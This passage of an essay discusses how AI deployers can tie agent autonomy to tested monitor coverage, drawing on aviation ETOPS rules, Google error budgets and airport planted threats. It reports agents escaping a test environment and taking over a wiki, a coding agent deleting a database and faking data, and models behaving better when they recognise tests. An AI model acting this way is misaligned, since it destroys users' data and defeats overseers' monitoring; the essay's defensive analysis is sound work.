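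Companies that build on OpenAI's models face a similar problem with scope. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. Coverage also depends on how a company connects to the model. The system can stop the agent on some connections, but on others it only sends alerts to companies that have set them up. It doesn't cover one widely used connection at all. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A company that dropped its approval prompts because "OpenAI monitors for misalignment" could be relying on a monitor that never examined its agents.

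### What case reports can and can't show

The Tempe case proves it is possible for a company to reduce supervision in order to run more vehicles, and for an operator to look away from the road even with a camera pointed at her. But a single case can't show how often such things happen, because it doesn't count the times when nothing went wrong. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and there are no accident reports for the trips on which operators braked in time.

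Studying only accidents can make a helpful safeguard look harmful. Suppose 1,000 companies add a monitor and cut human review, and 20 of them have a serious accident. Another 1,000 keep their reviewers and add no monitor, and 40 of them have one. Each of the 20 reports from the first group would describe a company that trusted a monitor and cut human review. Every report could be accurate, even though companies in that group were half as likely to have a serious accident as those in the second.

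Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was beforehand. Switching off Volvo's braking system looks reckless after a crash it might have prevented, but if the radars had interfered with each other and caused a crash, leaving it on might have looked reckless too. Records made before the accident help correct for this. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but its software didn't allow for them. The NTSB's criticism of that gap doesn't depend on hindsight, because Uber already knew about the danger.

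Companies often decide which AI agent incidents the public hears about. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI hadn't disclosed an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after a Reuters story. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. The number of incidents a company publishes therefore depends partly on how open it is, and a company that publishes none may be safe or may be withholding them.

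A company can also limit what outside investigators examine. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, wrote 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI must have decided to rely on the isolated test environment before the agents escaped from it. Investigators limited to that week would struggle to find out why OpenAI made that choice, or whether confidence in the isolation led it to omit other protections.

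Incident databases cover many more cases, but they can contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. Anyone using this entry to estimate how well backups work would count a successful recovery as a failure.

Comparing incidents with similar deployments that had no incident would be more informative. Suppose investigators found that in 30 of 50 serious agent failures, the company had added a safeguard and then cut human review within the previous six months. If the same had happened in only 15 of 50 similar deployments without a failure, that would support the suspicion that such cuts are dangerous, though companies under pressure might be more likely both to cut review and to have failures. If it had happened in 30 of the 50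 deployments without a failure, the pattern in the incident reports would be very weak evidence that the cuts are dangerous.

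## Rules that tie autonomy to tested coverage

Aviation regulators and some software companies set limits on risk in advance, rather than leaving investigators to show after an accident that a company gave a machine too much freedom. They measure performance and allow more risk-taking only while the results stay good enough. These rules are written on the assumption that people will use a safety gain to do more, and they cap how much more.

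### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

A twin-engine aircraft that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other. In 1953, American regulators told airlines to keep twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. Piston engines failed often, especially the more powerful ones. Eric Fortunato of Airbus explains in *ETOPS & EDTO* (2025) that large jet engines turned out to be about as reliable as small ones, so the old limit became hard to justify.

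The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, later relaxed it in steps. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The 2007 rules made longer distances possible, and the Airbus A350 now has European approval for up to 370 minutes. The middle column below gives the engine-failure limits in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The last column is a rough calculation for a ten-hour flight that stays as far from an airport as the rules allow (370 minutes in the last row), assuming that the engines fail independently.

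| Permitted time from an airport | Most engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 81 million |

Each step lets aircraft fly further from an airport, but the extension is warranted because the calculated risk per flight falls. Losing both engines takes two failures, so halving the engine shutdown rate cuts that risk to a quarter, while doubling the distance only doubles it. The FAA tested both the aircraft and the airline deploying it. It normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of experience with the type of aircraft and engine. Under its earlier guidance, an airline also normally had to fly 120-minute routes for a year before it could apply for 180-minute routes.

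Flights under these rules grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell by at least half. By 2007, twin-engine aircraft had largely displaced larger aircraft on North Atlantic routes (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). The FAA credits much of the improvement in engines to its design and maintenance requirements. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also improved. The FAA thinks they benefited from the same work, but jet engines might have become more reliable anyway.

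The engine shutdown rate also didn't cover every risk. The FAA describes two cases in which a twin-engine aircraft landed without any engine power. Both ran out of fuel, which better engines would not have prevented. One took off with too little fuel in 1983, and the other lost fuel in 2001 through a leak that the crew didn't know about. The 2007 rules required a low-fuel warning in new designs, and required fire suppression in the cargo hold to last for the longest permitted diversion.

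Later, engineers found that the engines on some Boeing 787s might not fail independently. When one engine stops, pilots run the other harder, and Rolls-Royce had found that long periods at high thrust could make certain blades vibrate and crack. In April 2018 the FAA let airlines keep flying these aircraft but required them to stay within 140 minutes of an airport instead of 330, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Similarly, an AI deployer with evidence that its monitor and its reviewers miss the same errors could narrow the agent's permissions until it has a better second check.

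### Google's error budgets

Google ties the pace of software releases to a reliability target. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample policy for a game service that must answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failures. While the service stays within budget, its developers release new versions as usual. If it exceeds the budget, they stop all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. Stopping changes helps because they cause roughly 70% of outages.

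This is a deliberate version of Wilde's thermostat, with a written target. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats the target as both a minimum and a maximum, because a service that is far more reliable than it needs to be could have been changing faster. If a new safeguard prevented half of the outages, Google would expect its developers to offset most of that gain by releasing faster, and would regard this as success.

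That is reasonable when a failure means someone has to reload a page. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* gives pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the principle that 100% reliability is the wrong target. An agent that can delete a hospital's records is closer to those exceptions. Google also distinguishes between kinds of failure. If a contacts app fails to load profile pictures, engineers fix it promptly, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, taking down the whole service may be appropriate. If a deployer put all of an agent's errors into one budget, a month with few minor mistakes could leave enough of the budget unused to allow a serious leak.

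The method needs a count that is hard to dispute. At Google, a monitoring system that acts as a neutral third party measures uptime, as USENIX (2015) describes. Thurgood's policy also requires developers to work on reliability if they find that misclassified errors should have used up the budget. Harm from agents is harder to count than failed requests, because a failed request produces an error message while a copied password may go unnoticed.

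Companies may also be reluctant to enforce the limit. Google Cloud (2018) calls a release freeze a drastic last resort and suggests alternatives, such as agreeing to spend more time on reliability. In a Google Cloud worked example, half of a service fails for an hour and nobody can find the cause. The service has exceeded its budget, but engineers pause new features only after the first week.

There is little evidence that error budgets improve reliability. In *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, McCoy and Forsgren (2020) found that 46% of the companies they surveyed set reliability targets, called service level objectives (SLOs). They support the benefits with case studies of two companies, without a comparison group. Error budgets are better evidence that a company can write down a limit on risk and use it to settle arguments about speed.

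### Waymo's freeway pause

A company can earn permission to run driverless cars on one kind of road at a time. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. At that rate, its cars could drive more than five times as far as those drivers before having as many injury crashes.

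On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

The two findings are compatible because an average over 270 million miles is strong evidence about ordinary driving but little evidence about situations that cars seldom meet, such as a closed freeway. By stopping only the freeway rides, Waymo kept the service running where the evidence for it was still good. But this was its second freeway pause of the year, so it matters what standard the cars had to meet before they returned after the first. A test on simulated closures, with a pass mark published in advance, would give regulators a clearer reason to let the cars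 back than a period without incidents.

### Planted test cases

Supervisors need testing too. Airport X-ray systems can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag. If the screener misses it, the system reveals the test. The airport learns what share of planted threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats much more often than they otherwise would.

People miss more threats when threats are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. But Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their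 last answer, so some may have been hasty key presses rather than failures to see the target.

These laboratory results support planting cases to keep people alert, although people who expect more threats also tend to raise more false alarms. Airports can't easily measure whether planted images help screeners catch real bombs, because screeners almost never see one. For the same reason, a high score on planted images shows only that screeners can spot threats like those in the image library.

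OpenAI tests its containment by having its strongest models continually look for ways out of the environment that isolates models in training. An airport's planted images measure recall on known threats, whereas OpenAI's models may find a weakness nobody had thought to list, which would widen the test's scope. But if they find nothing, OpenAI can't tell whether the containment is sound or the models searched badly. It could check how well they search by secretly adding harmless weaknesses and counting how many they report.

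### A procedure for agents

An AI deployer could combine these practices in six steps:

1. List the kinds of harmful action the agent could take. Anthropic's rules for Claude Code's checker offer a starting point. There are more than twenty, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.
2. Plant cases of each kind and count how many the safeguards stop.
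3. Set permissions separately for each kind. Where the safeguards don't look, keep human approval or remove the agent's access.
4. Cap the number of tasks, so that the expected harm stays within a limit chosen beforehand.
5. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, its tools or the monitor.
6. Withdraw permissions if recall falls below the figure used to set them.

The cap in step 4 is

most tasks = harm tolerated / (harmful attempts per task × share missed)

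Suppose a software company wants an agent to do maintenance work without approval prompts. The numbers below are invented, except the planning figures, which are calculated from the test results. Each planning figure is the highest miss rate consistent with the tests at 95% confidence.

| Harmful action | Attempts per 1,000 tasks | Planted cases stopped | Miss rate to plan for | Harm tolerated | Most tasks a month |
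|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting colleagues' work | 4 | 180 of 200 | 14% | 2 a month | 3,600 |
| Sending private data outside | 0.5 | 300 of 300 | 1% | 1 in 4 years | 4,200 |
| Changing the live customer database | 0.2 | Monitor doesn't examine these | 100% | 1 in 4 years | 100 |

The company removes the agent's access to the live database and caps its work at 3,500 tasks a month, just below the lower of the two remaining limits. If the company had left the access in place, it should have expected more than eight harmful database changes a year, even though the monitor had done well in every test.

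The attempts column is as important as the tests, and a company can easily get it wrong. *Minimal Oversight* describes "masking", which happens when people correct an agent's work and the finished work doesn't show how often the agent was wrong. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work might conclude that the agent no longer needs reviewers. The company therefore has to count what the agent tried to do before anyone stopped it. This takes a long trial, because even 10,000 tasks would produce only about five attempts to send private data outside.

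Suppose the company then switches to a better model that tries to overwrite colleagues' work half as often, or twice per 1,000 tasks. Its attempts are harder to recognise, and the monitor stops only 140 of 200 planted cases that imitate them. The company should now plan for a miss rate of 36%, so the cap falls to about 2,800 tasks a month. Although the new model makes fewer attempts, the company should give it less unsupervised work until the monitor improves.

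AI companies replace models too quickly to collect years of experience with each one. Aviation had a similar problem with new aircraft. Starting with the Boeing 777, the FAA let manufacturers substitute much more demanding tests for service experience. Manufacturers had to show that they had removed relevant flaws found in their earlier designs, and fly the longest permitted diversions on one engine. An AI deployer could likewise test a new model on every case where earlier models failed before giving it the permissions they had.

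For step 6, the company could plant 50 overwriting cases each month. With a 10% miss rate, it expects five misses. If it restores approval prompts whenever ten or more are missed, it will do so unnecessarily about once every three years. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, it has a 56% chance of noticing in the first month and about an 80% chance within two. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but interrupt work unnecessarily more often.

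### Rare harms and small samples

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of a given kind of action, a company needs about 300 cases without a miss. To show fewer than 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Anthropic had 52 real overeager actions to test on. If it divided them equally among its four groups of rules, each group would have 13, and even if the monitor caught all 13, a miss rate of up to 21% would still be plausible.

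Artificial cases are easy to produce in bulk, but Anthropic's checker did worse on real ones. A company could set aside some real cases for testing, compare the miss rates on real and artificial cases of the same kind, and allow for the difference in the miss rate it plans around. For catastrophic actions, it may never have enough cases of either kind. It should then rely on removing the access those actions require, which doesn't depend on estimating a small miss rate.

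Small samples also make automatic penalties unfair. In an example from the FAA, an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single engine shutdown puts it above the limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for twelve months, while an airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw approval because of a high rate alone. It first checks whether the failures share a cause and whether the airline has fixed it. A small company with one serious agent incident deserves the same kind of examination, but relying on judgement gives its managers room to excuse themselves.

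### Recognised tests and disputed counts

Models that recognise tests affect some parts of the procedure more than others. The agent's behaviour doesn't affect the monitor's measured recall if the company substitutes a harmful command for the one the agent proposed, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. But if the agent behaves better during the trial than in real work, the company will underestimate its harmful attempts and set the cap too high. Counting attempts in a random sample of real work would help correct this. If the monitor is itself an AI model, it might also recognise planted commands, so they need to look like ordinary ones.

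People can also game a limit by changing what counts toward it. Airlines and manufacturers pressed the FAA to count fewer events as engine shutdowns. The FAA agreed to exclude engines that restart themselves automatically, but insisted on counting cases where a pilot briefly switched an engine off and on, even if the engine then ran normally. The FAA also excluded engines that kept running without producing the desired thrust, because nobody had shut them down. That definition is clear, but it leaves out losses of thrust that may matter just as much to an aircraft over the ocean.

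Harmful agent actions are harder to define than engine shutdowns. Turan had three AI-simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. A company could stay within its limit by choosing the pragmatic reviewer. Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases, however, so human reviewers judging ordinary work might agree more often.

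Someone who gains nothing from higher volume should write the incident definitions, choose the planted cases and keep those cases secret. When the company changes a definition, it should keep counting incidents under the old one for a while as well. If the count drops under the new definition but stays level under the old one, the agents haven't become safer, and the company has no grounds for raising the cap.
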